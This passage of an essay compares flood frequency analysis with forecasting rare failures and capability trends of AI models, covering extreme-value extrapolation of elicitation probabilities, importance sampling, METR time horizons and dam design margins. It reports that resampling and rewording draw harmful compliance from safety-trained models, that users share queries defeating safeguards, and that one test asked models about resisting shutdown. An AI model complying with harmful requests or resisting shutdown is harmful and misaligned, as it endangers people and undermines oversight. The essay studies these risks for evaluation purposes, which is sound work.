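Vorogushyn and colleagues suspect that the largest floods come from different processes than the rest, which would make the record a mixed sample. Most of the yearly peaks at Altenahr occur in winter, but the floods of 1804, 1888, 1910, 2016 and 2021 all came in summer. If floods from rare summer storms have their own distribution, no single GEV can describe both groups, and the winter floods are of little use for estimating the summer ones. Fitting each group separately would be better in principle, but the record contains very few floods from these summer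 storms.

Deposits on the flood plain can extend the record further. *Fluvial deposits of the Ahr River reveal recurring high magnitude flood events* describes traces of the 2021, 1910 and 1804 floods and of an unknown one from around the sixth century. Christoph Zielhofer of Leipzig University, who led the study, said in a press release on the German science news service idw that such floods "are not the exception but the rule" in the valley. Sediment is better evidence that a flood happened than of how large it was. Later floods can also wash deposits away, so a gap in the layers doesn't prove that there were no floods.

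Planners can use an old flood without giving it a probability. Vorogushyn and colleagues ran the 1804 discharge through a hydraulic model of the valley, and the simulated flood area was close to that of 2021, though somewhat smaller. They recommend that official maps show the largest reliably documented flood alongside those estimated statistically.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

An AI developer who tests a model on 1,000 queries and sees no failure is in a similar position to a hydrologist with a short record that contains no large floods. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that such a result can't distinguish a failure probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

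Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query will usually pass a single test whether that chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion, so one test rarely distinguishes the two. If the behaviour is a particular output, the researchers can calculate the chance from the model's token probabilities without sampling. Otherwise, they have to sample many responses to the same query.

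They convert each probability p into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score ψ rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. The researchers take the ten highest scores in the test and estimate, for each, the fraction S of all queries that would score higher. They then fit a straight line to ln S against ψ. To forecast the probability for the riskiest of n queries in deployment, they extend the line to S = 1/n, read off the score and convert it back into a probability.

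The straight line is equivalent to a power law in the number of queries:

$$-\ln p_n = K n^{-k}$$

Here p_n is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, and K and k come from the fitted line. The left-hand side is the model's loss on the unwanted output, so the formula is a scaling law with no floor, with the number of queries in place of compute. Jones and colleagues mention this resemblance as one reason to expect a straight line.

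For example, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The exponent of ten has gone from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Exponent of ten | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
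| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A test of 1,000 queries, with one response to each, would almost certainly find no failure. Extending the line still gives a forecast that a deployment of a million queries will include one that fails about once in 15 tries. But the forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the exponent at 1,000 queries were −4.4 instead of −4, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about a quarter as high.

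Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000, extrapolating by a factor of 10 to 900. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average miss was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

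For comparison, the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The bell curve's forecasts were off by a factor of about 250 on average, and they were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. The likely reason is that most queries carry almost no risk and dominated the fit, as ordinary floods did on the Ahr. A curve fitted to all the queries can therefore be inaccurate for the few risky ones.

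Raising the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 also cut the average error from a factor of about 100 to a factor of about 20. In a separate experiment, language models answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting a shutdown, and the average error was only about 15%. The probabilities in that experiment were much larger, so there was less room for error.

A deployment of a billion queries is a million times larger than a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching such a scale takes only slightly more extrapolation on logarithmic axes. The flood example is a reason for caution, because their straight line is the tail of a GEV with a shape of zero, the same assumption that put the return period of a flood of 547 at three million years instead of 1,000. If the scores have a heavier tail, the forecast will be too low, and the error will grow with the number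 of queries.

### Dangerous inputs missing from the test

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors in this method come from. Some of the error is sampling noise, which tends to push the forecasts up. The usual formula gives the i-th highest of m scores a probability of i/(m + 1), and Vorogushyn and colleagues plotted their floods the same way. The formula is correct on average for the probability but not for its logarithm, which the line uses. Other plotting formulas remove this bias but not the noise.

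Curvature in the tail can also make the forecast too high or too low. The most troublesome source of error is a rare kind of input that the test doesn't contain, the equivalent of the Ahr's summer storms. Suppose one deployment query in 10,000 is of a kind the model handles very badly. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of including one, while a deployment of a million will include about 100. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting method can make up for the missing inputs.

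The problem also appears with real data. Schwarzer and Niekum used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest score among 2,050. That is an extrapolation factor of only about 8, but the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

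Their remedy is to train the model so that its behavior in deployment is easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small simulated test and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment result from the test, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. They let a score influence training only in the direction that would lower the score, to discourage the model from becoming more predictable by becoming riskier. The squared forecast error on new inputs fell by a factor of 60 in a password-guarding game and 14 in a simulated maze with rare traps. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a median factor of 3.3 for the smallest model they show in detail.

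Developers can retrain a model to make its rare failures easier to forecast, an advantage hydrologists don't have with floods. Retraining helps only with kinds of input that appear in the training set. That set can be much larger than an ordinary test set, but both may lack a new kind of attack.

### Measuring small probabilities directly

Researchers can avoid some of the extrapolation by making rare events happen more often in the test. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this with importance sampling. They sampled responses from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

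Suppose the altered model gives a harmful response 20% of the time, and each such response is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimated rate for the original is then 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 responses from the altered model would contain about 100 harmful ones, while a sample of 500 from the original would probably contain none. In tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

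Angell and colleagues also showed that testing a single response to each request can miss most of the harmful requests a model will sometimes comply with. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to bypass the models' safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely response, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

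Small changes in wording also had a large effect. For one request to that model, the estimated probability of a harmful response rose from about one in 10 million to 28% in the worst of 25 rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

Angell and colleagues tested forecasts of the risk from unseen queries by randomly splitting 7,725 reworded requests and using 30% of them to predict the highest risk among the rest. The predictions were close, but the test was easy. The second set was only about 2.3 times as large as the first, and most of the original requests probably had rewordings in both.

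In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used a method called splitting to estimate how often a model would choose a particular token when the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of cases reach the first level, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on through nine levels, the probability of reaching the last is 0.1^9, or one in a billion. At each level, the computer discards the cases that fall short, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly.

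The copies represent the numbers inside the network just before it chooses a token, and the method has to assume how these numbers are distributed. A heavy-tailed distribution worked much better than a bell curve, but some estimates were still far too low. Parulekar and Liu traced the clearest cases to a mismatch between the assumed tail and the actual one. The method replaces an assumption about the rare outputs with one about the network's internal numbers, so its estimates still depend on the shape of a tail.

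No method was best for every purpose. Splitting was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, another method did better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu could compare the methods only because they used very small models, which they could test on more than four billion random inputs. Even that many inputs would contain only about four examples of an event with a probability of one in a billion.

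For failures that are less rare, counting may be enough. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next response in recent ChatGPT conversations, and counted cases of 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast their rates after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates in real use. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, when the true rate was 35.2.

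Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the tools available to the model. Changes in what users asked mattered less. Without the environmental differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This somewhat supports Jones and colleagues' assumption that test queries can represent deployment queries, at least for failures common enough to be counted.

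Outside researchers can use public conversations in the same way. OpenAI found that 95% of forecasts from one public collection were within about a factor of 11 of the real rates. But counting cannot measure the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 3 in 100,000 responses. A failure at a third of that rate would still occur 10,000 times in a billion responses.

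### Repeated draws and a single history

A return period describes something that repeats. A river has a largest flood every year, and a chatbot receives new queries every second, so a probability of 1% or one in a million corresponds to a frequency that somebody could measure, given enough years or queries.

Neither floods nor queries to a model are fully independent of one another. Floods can cluster in wet periods. A user who finds a query that defeats a model's safeguards can repeat it and share it with others, so a failure that should occur once in a billion independent queries might occur thousands of times in a day. Jones and colleagues did not model attackers who adapt in this way.

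METR has measured dozens of models, but they are successive points in a single history of AI progress, and many of them share methods, chips and training data. Someone who fitted a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to the largest yearly gains in time horizon since 2019 would have seven values and no reason to think that the eighth would come from the same distribution. Calling a sudden jump in capabilities a "100-year event" would be meaningless without a population of comparable years.

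A forecaster can still give a 5% probability that time horizons will stop growing for the next two years. That probability is a degree of belief, and it has to be based on what the forecaster knows about chips, spending and research. Other people can check the forecaster's record by collecting many of their 5% predictions and seeing whether about one in 20 came true. Even a good record wouldn't make the 5% a measured frequency, because the next two years will happen only once.

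## Projecting a trend when the process is changing

A return period calculated from past floods applies to future floods only under stationarity, the assumption that the probability distribution of floods stays the same. Urban growth, dams and climate change can all alter that distribution, so hydrologists have argued since 2008 about when to keep the assumption and what could replace it. AI forecasters have a similar problem. They expect models to improve, but when they extend a trend, they assume that its growth rate will hold.

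### The dispute over stationarity

Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued in *Stationarity is dead* that climate change had made stationarity unsafe as a default assumption in water planning. Hydrologists already knew how to allow for dams, drainage and growing cities, because they could study each kind of change in other river basins and check their methods against past data. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) later explained in *On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'* that climate change is different because it affects the whole planet, and there is no other planet to test the methods on.

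Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, replied that stationarity is a property of a model, not of a river. A stationary model can produce wet and dry decades even though its probabilities stay fixed. A model with a trend has more constants to estimate from the same record, so its estimates vary more from one sample of years to another. They can therefore be worse overall, even if the trend is right and makes them less biased.

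They also argued that a hydrologist can use a changing model only if they know how the distribution will change, which requires a known cause, such as the measured growth of a city upstream. An unpredictable change only adds uncertainty. Suppose that yearly floods scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 30, and that the mean varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 20. The floods then follow a fixed distribution with a standard deviation of √(30² + 20²), or about 36. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis would therefore respond to unknown change by widening the distribution rather than adding a trend to it.

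In *Stationarity is undead*, Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) reworked three published studies of American rivers and added confidence intervals. They concluded that fitting a model that changes over time, without a well-defined cause for the change, may not make estimates of extreme floods more accurate, and that a wrong choice of model can easily give physically inconsistent results. In such cases they recommended a stationary model with a full account of its uncertainty.

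A trend in the record may also be part of a longer swing, because wet years tend to cluster. Slater, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Nonstationary weather and water extremes*, warn that a 30-year shift may be a temporary excursion in a 100-year record or a result of the chosen start and end dates. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* similarly notes that local trends are everywhere in longer records but don't continue in one direction. The National Research Council's *Improving American River Flood Frequency Analyses* (1999) adds that by the time planners recognize a new regime, the climate may be about to switch again.

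In their 2015 reply, Milly and colleagues accepted much of this. They agreed that extra constants make estimates more variable, and said they had never proposed identifying the effects of climate change from flow records alone. But they argued that failing to find a trend is weak evidence that there isn't one, because if a river can have very long natural swings, hardly any record is long enough to rule out stationarity. Physics gives good reason to expect a trend, and a dam designed today has to last for decades while the effect grows. They also noted that critics who widen their error bands to allow for climate change are themselves assuming that the distribution will change.

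The two sides agreed more than their titles suggest. Both opposed extending a trend fitted to the flow record alone, and both accepted a model that changes over time if the cause of the change was known and predictable. They differed mainly on whether climate models were good enough for this. Milly and colleagues called those models uncertain and insufficiently tested, but thought planners should still account for climate change. They did not claim that anyone had found a replacement for stationarity.

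### What happens to the return period

The usual way to model a changing river is to let one or more constants of the flood distribution vary. Sharma, Ghimire and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Characterization of Uncertainties Surrounding Fluvial Flood Hazard Estimates*, used a GEV distribution with the location

$$\mu(t) = \mu_0 + \mu_1\,\varphi(t)$$

where φ can be the year itself or some measured quantity that changes over time. For nine gauges in Nepal, they used an index of the difference in sea temperature between two parts of the Indian Ocean. This links the floods to a possible cause, but to forecast floods with it, a hydrologist also has to forecast the index. In their study, uncertainty about the values of the constants affected the results more than the choice between a changing and an unchanging model.

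A modest drift can greatly change a return period. In the earlier example of a GEV distribution with a location of 100, a scale of 30 and a shape of 0.2, the 100-year flood was 326. If the location rises by 0.5 a year, it reaches 125 after 50 years, and a flood of 326 then has a return period of 71 years. If the scale also grows by a quarter over that time, the return period falls to 39 years.

A 100-year flood normally has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the average wait for one is 100 years. When the probability changes over time, these two meanings of "return period" no longer agree. One response is to fix the size of the flood and update its return period, as *Global changes in 20-year, 50-year, and 100-year river floods* does for floods whose return periods were assessed in 1970. But an updated return period gives the probability for only one year, so it doesn't describe the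 risk over a dike's lifetime.

Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, proposed that engineers specify the years a structure will be in use and the chance of failure they will accept over that whole period. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities of a damaging flood in each of N years, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_N)$$

A constant annual probability of 1% gives a 26% chance of at least one flood over 30 years, as in the mortgage calculation. If the annual probability instead rises steadily from 1% to 2% over those years, the chance is 36%.

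Rootzén and Katz illustrated the method with an imaginary dike. The highest water level each year follows a GEV distribution with a shape of 0.1 and a location and scale that both start at 1 metre and grow by 2 millimetres a year. To have a 5% chance of flooding between 2015 and 2064, the dike must withstand a level of 11.5 metres. If an engineer assumed the 2015 distribution would stay the same, they would choose 10.9 metres, and the chance of flooding would be about 6.5%. A dike built for 2065 to 2114 would need to withstand 12.6 metres.

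The average wait for a flood above 11.5 metres is a much less useful guide because it depends on what happens after the dike's planned life. The wait is 251 years if the drift continues indefinitely and 788 years if it stops in 2064, but the chance of flooding during the planned life is 5% in both cases.

A chance of failure over a stated period is clearer than a return period, but the engineer still has to predict how the process will change. Rootzén and Katz's formula converts the yearly probabilities into a design, but the engineer can't use it to check whether those probabilities are right.

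### Testing changing models on American rivers

Luke, Vrugt and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, tested whether a fitted trend improves predictions. They took 1,250 American records of yearly flood peaks, fitted models to the first half of each and predicted the distribution of floods in the second half. They compared three ways of doing this:

- The stationary model used one fixed distribution for the whole record.
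- The extrapolated model fitted a trend to the first half and continued it through the second.
- The updated stationary model fitted the same trend but froze the distribution at its value at the end of the first half.

The stationary model did best overall. Continuing the trend rarely helped, even on rivers where the trend continued. Where physical changes in the river basin had affected floods in the first half, the updated stationary model was strongly preferred to both alternatives. Luke and colleagues recommend it for assessing current risk on such rivers.

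Extending a trend can make a prediction worse even when the trend is real and continues. Suppose a hydrologist has a 40-year record in which yearly flood peaks scatter around a slowly rising mean with a standard deviation of s, and wants to predict the mean 20 years after the record ends. The standard error of the fitted slope is about s√(12/n³), where n is the number of years, or 0.014s per year. The target is 40 years from the middle of the record, so extending the slope multiplies this error by 40, to 0.55s. Ignoring the trend and using the record's mean avoids that error but misses 40 years of real change. On average, the two methods do equally well when the true slope is the same size as its standard error, and extending the trend does worse when the true slope is smaller.

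Freezing the distribution at the end of the record is a compromise, because it multiplies the slope's error by only 20 and misses only 20 years of change. In this example it has the smallest average squared error when the true slope is between 0.6 and 1.7 standard errors. A standard test usually fails to detect trends that weak.

Longer records make trends more useful, because doubling the length of the record cuts the slope's standard error by a factor of 2.8. Preliminary results from Luke, Sanders and colleagues (2015), in *Flood Risk Analysis Using Non-Stationary Models*, are consistent with this. The stationary model predicted better for about 70% of records with a trend, but the changing model predicted better for every record longer than 55 years. The changing model also did markedly better when trends were identified from measures such as the share of rainfall that runs off into the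 river, instead of from the flood peaks. A rise in that share is evidence of a change in the basin, such as new paving, whereas a run of high peaks may be chance.

The updated model resembles a proposal from the defenders of stationarity. *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* (Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, 2015) recommends adjusting past observations to represent future conditions and then using a stationary model. For example, if a city has doubled its paved area, a hydrologist could estimate how large each old flood would have been with the extra paving. Another option is to split the record where it changes abruptly. *Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions* tested this on 84 American gauges, each with more than 100 years of data, and found it improved estimates for some regions and types of site.

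US agencies have been slow to settle on a method for handling change. Bulletin 17C, the federal guideline for flood frequency, gives no guidance on how to include it, according to *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States*. Engineers also use a national rainfall atlas from NOAA, the US weather agency, that assumes stationarity. NOAA planned its successor, Atlas 15, in two volumes. The first would account for trends in past rainfall, and the second would use climate models to adjust those figures for the future. Engineers could then see how much of a design value comes from observation and how much from projection.

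A projection also depends on a hydrological model that turns future weather into river flow. Poudel and colleagues at Cornell University (2026) found that existing models become less reliable as the climate changes, according to ENN's *AI Improves Flood Projections Under Climate Change*. They recommend supplementing physics-based models with AI ones and making estimates for whole regions instead of single sites. Keeping the physics-based models matters because the plain neural network that Baste and colleagues tested couldn't predict floods above a fixed ceiling.

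### The window decides the AI forecast

METR's time horizons show a much clearer trend than most rivers do, but the rate depends on where the fit begins. METR estimated doubling times of about seven months since 2019, 4.3 months since 2023, and about three months since 2024. The table shows what each rate implies. Its last column starts from the 5.3-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

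| Start of the fit | Doubling time | Growth over two years | Projected horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 13-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 48-fold | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 300-fold | 93 hours |

The forecast depends mostly on which window the forecaster chooses. METR's interval for the doubling time in the fit from 2023 is 107 to 161 days, or growth of 23-fold to about 110-fold over two years. The forecasts from the other two windows lie outside that range. The interval doesn't include uncertainty about which window to use, much as the textbook error band for a line doesn't include uncertainty about whether a line is the right shape.

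The estimated trend also depends on the tasks used to measure it. The doubling time from 2023 was 165 days on METR's older suite and 131 days on the newer one, which would mean 21-fold and 48-fold growth over two years, respectively. The newer suite steepened the trend because it lowered the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions and raised those of most of the recent models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

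A short window contains fewer models, so a few unusual ones can change the slope. If a forecaster chooses the window after noticing that recent progress looks fast, the estimate will tend to be too high, because chance can also make progress look fast. Slater and colleagues' warning about start and end dates applies here.

METR's data show clear growth, whereas the rise in a river's floods is often hard to tell from noise, so Luke and colleagues' results don't support forecasting no progress. For AI, the growth rate is the quantity that may or may not be stationary. The stationary model's counterpart uses the growth rate from the whole record. An updated model would use the recent rate and hold it constant, and an extrapolated one would assume that growth keeps getting faster. By analogy with the rivers, the recent rate is the better choice if something identifiable changed in how developers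 build models, and the long-run rate is safer if the speed-up could be noise.

### Is the acceleration real?

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, sped up at about the same time. It began rising about twice as fast in early 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January 2026 update. Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks, so a quirk in METR's tasks can't easily explain its acceleration. But the two measures are not independent, because they cover many of the same models and both could rise faster if developers concentrated on the skills that benchmarks test well.

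In this period, developers began to put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which could plausibly explain why horizons began to grow faster even though growth in total training compute hardly changed. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis would ask for this kind of explanation, but it falls short of their standard because nobody has a reliable formula for how much reinforcement learning should raise the growth rate.

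The same cause gives a reason to expect the burst to end. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the compute used for pretraining. After two tenfold increases it uses as much as pretraining, and it can't keep growing at that pace unless the developer's whole budget grows nearly as fast. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 and a return to doubling about every seven months. The gains from the burst would remain, so after two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons would be about ten times as long as if they had kept doubling every seven.

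Some of the acceleration could still come from the measurements. METR's suite consists mostly of software tasks, which AI companies work especially hard to improve at. Horizons may also have grown faster than abilities for a while after GPT-4, as the best models passed through the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that the 80% horizon, unlike the 50% one, stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and then returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3, though at a higher level.

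Events since January allow a rough test. The figure reported for GPT-6 Astra in November, a working week or 40 hours, is close to the 37 hours implied by the fit from 2023. The fit from 2019 implied 19 hours and the fit from 2024 implied 93. This suggests that growth did not fall back to the seven-month rate in 2026, and that the fastest estimate was too fast. The test is weak because the 40 hours come from a new set of tasks, and METR considers a twofold error from the choice of tasks quite possible. Depending on its direction, an error of that size would make the fit from 2019 or the fit from 2024 look right instead.

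*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, October 2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, which agrees with the middle window and is almost the same as in January. However, METR's old chart had stopped in May, so the estimate provides little information about the second half of the year. A fit to more than three years of data also responds slowly to a recent change.

### Long tasks that break into short ones

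Horizons could start growing faster again even if models keep improving at the same rate. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide because each step depends on the last, but a project that takes one person a year usually consists of many smaller tasks that a team can share. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, METR's Ajeya Cotra compares such projects to an elementary maths test with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred 30-second tasks.

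If this were completely true, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any length by dividing it among many copies of itself. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But it could work for many software projects, and the measured horizon would then rise very steeply. One of Cotra's colleagues therefore suggested measuring a task by how long it would take a large human team. One person's time and a team's time are similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours, which covers nearly everything in METR's old suite. They could differ greatly for longer tasks, and a trend in one would then be a poor guide to the other.

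### How recent AI forecasts turned out

Cotra's forecast shows how quickly a careful extrapolation can go out of date. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra had raised the median because progress might be speeding up. A few weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

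Cotra then judged the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Cotra had raised the forecast by a factor of four because of one surprising model, whose own horizon was very uncertain. If the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra are about right, the January median was too low and the new guess was too high, with the actual result at the edge of the original range.

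In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, missed by the most, along with the public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

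Todd, who had been more bullish than most, also made a large error, forecasting that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. The 62-point miss may exaggerate the error in timing, because scores rise fastest in the middle of an S-shaped curve, so a model that arrives a year early can beat a forecast by a huge margin. Even after any reasonable allowance for this, the forecast was poor.

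A trend can break in either direction, so doubt about extrapolation is not by itself a reason to expect a slowdown. An unreliable forecast is as likely to be too low as too high unless there is specific evidence about which way it errs. These errors are evidence that most forecasters expected too little progress. Whitfill and colleagues' model of a compute slowdown also projected less progress than has since occurred.

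Adding a large amount to every forecast would be a poor way to correct for past underestimates. Todd's review covers 18 months, and nearly all the forecasts concern the same few companies and their models. A single unexpected acceleration could have caused most of the misses, just as one storm can flood ten neighbouring rivers. If so, the misses are not independent evidence that forecasters always underestimate AI. Company leaders slightly overestimated progress, and Cotra's February revision probably did as well.

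### Forecasts that affect what they predict

A flood estimate has no effect on the rain, though it may lead a city to build a levee, which can send more water downstream. Forecasts of AI progress can influence the progress itself. If investors expect horizons to double every four months, they will pay for more chips and data centres, which makes fast growth more likely. A forecast of stagnation could reduce that spending and make stagnation more likely. An alarming forecast can also become less likely to come true if governments or developers respond by slowing the work down.

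A successful forecast is harder to interpret when people can act to keep the trend going. The trend may continue because the underlying process is stable, or because people believed in it and spent what was needed to sustain it. In the second case, the trend depends on continued spending. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the growth in compute can't last much beyond 2030, because by then continuing it would cost trillions of dollars.

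AI also affects its own development more directly, because developers use their models to write code and run experiments. Better models can therefore shorten the time needed to build the next ones. The forum post estimates that if the recent pace continued through 2027, models in early 2028 would have horizons of about six months, which would probably let companies do their research about twice as fast. Nobody has measured what horizon would produce that speedup, so the estimate is a guess. In February, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 and considered it much more likely over the following three to five years.

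Feedback is easy to miss while its effect is small. Suppose horizons now double in 131 days and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, because better models speed up research. Alternatively, each doubling might take 10% longer, because good ideas become harder to find.

| Each doubling takes | Growth after one year | Growth after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 6-fold | 25-fold |
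| The same time | 7-fold | 48-fold |
| 10% less than the last | 9-fold | 210-fold |

The fastest and slowest cases differ by a factor of only 1.4 after one year, which is well within the error of a single time horizon, but by a factor of more than eight after two years. The accelerating case can't continue indefinitely, since it would fit infinitely many doublings into about 3.6 years. Something would have to limit it, such as the supply of chips or the time experiments take, but the horizons measured so far don't show when.

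Milly and colleagues' argument about missed trends applies more strongly here. A forecaster who waits for time horizons alone to prove an acceleration may learn of it only after most of it has happened. With rivers, changes in runoff were a more useful sign than a run of high floods. For AI, it may similarly be better to measure how long developers take to go from an idea to a tested result, and how much of that work their models do. If research is getting faster, those measurements could show it before time horizons do.

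## Deciding how much weight and margin an extrapolation gets

Engineers who doubt a flood estimate still have to decide how high to build the dam. They can add some height for safety, design for the largest flood they believe possible, or compare the cost of a stronger dam with the chance that a weaker one will fail. All three methods depend on assumptions about floods that nobody has observed.

### Extra height

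Freeboard is the distance from the water level of a dam or levee's design flood, the flood engineers plan for it to withstand, up to the top of the structure. It allows for waves, settling of the bank and errors in the flood estimate. In the United States, a river levee generally needs at least three feet of freeboard above the 100-year flood before flood insurance maps show the land behind it as protected.

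A fixed height is easy to specify and inspect, but the protection it adds varies from river to river. Suppose a design flood is 10 metres deep in a wide channel, where discharge is proportional to depth to the power of 1.67. One extra metre lets the channel carry 17% more water. In the earlier example of a GEV distribution with location 100 and scale 30, a flood 17% larger than the 100-year flood has a return period of about 390 years if the shape is 0, but only about 200 if it is 0.2.

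Freeboard also works only if the design flood is roughly right. The Ahr flood of 2021 was at least four times the official 100-year flood. By the same formula, a channel would have to be 2.3 times as deep to carry it, so no ordinary freeboard would have been enough.

### The largest flood thought possible

For dams and nuclear plants whose failure would be disastrous, US engineers have tried to design for a flood that no other flood could exceed. They start from the probable maximum precipitation, traditionally defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area and time. They then estimate the probable maximum flood, which is the largest flood they can reasonably expect this rain to cause.

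To estimate the rainfall, meteorologists take the most extreme storms on record and decide which of them could have struck the river basin. They then scale up each storm's rain to allow for wetter air. If a storm dropped 500 millimetres from air that held 50 millimetres of water vapour, and the air there could have held 70, they multiply the rain by 70/50 to get 700 millimetres.

The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) found no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper limit. Storms have exceeded past estimates of the maximum. Studies have not supported the assumption that rain increases in proportion to moisture, and meteorologists use judgement to decide how far from its original location a storm could occur. Estimates for much of the eastern United States depend heavily on how far they are willing to move one storm,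 which hit Smethport, Pennsylvania, in 1942. The record of 780 millimetres in four and a half hours from that storm is based on rain collected in a mason jar.

The National Academies therefore recommended redefining the maximum as a depth of rain with an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded during a stated climate period. Someone then has to choose that probability. Existing estimates of the maximum have an annual chance of being exceeded of very roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. The United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, so a standard of 1 in 10,000 would mean about two catastrophic failures a year, which the National Academies thought society would probably not accept. A standard of 1 in 10 million would mean about one failure in 600 years.

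Stating a probability is more honest than giving a supposed ceiling, but the probability is hard to estimate from records that cover only decades or about a century. The National Academies propose simulating very large numbers of storms with detailed climate models, and expect this to become practical within a decade. A US law, *Improving probable maximum precipitation estimates*, requires NOAA to plan an update within six years of the report, then at least every ten years.

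The National Academies call the old standard successful because floods beyond the design criteria have rarely caused dam failures. This suggests the margins were ample on average, but it can't show which dams have much less protection than the rest.

### Weighing cost against the chance of failure

In risk-based design, engineers set the margin according to what a failure would cost. A purely economic version adds height until another metre would cost more than the damage it would prevent on average. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which oversees many dams in the western states, also limits the expected loss of life to one death per 1,000 years of service. If a failure would kill N people and has a return period of T years, the rule is

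$$\frac{N}{T} \le \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

so T must be at least 1,000 times N. This avoids the claim that any dam is perfectly safe, but it needs an estimate of T far beyond any record.

Pueblo Dam in Colorado shows how much that estimate can change. Engineers designed it to pass the probable maximum flood as estimated in the 1970s, but a later estimate was large enough to overtop the dam. A separate study found that a failure would kill 131 to 376 people, depending on the time of day. To keep expected deaths to an average of one per 1,000 years, the return period of overtopping has to be at least 131,000 to 376,000 years.

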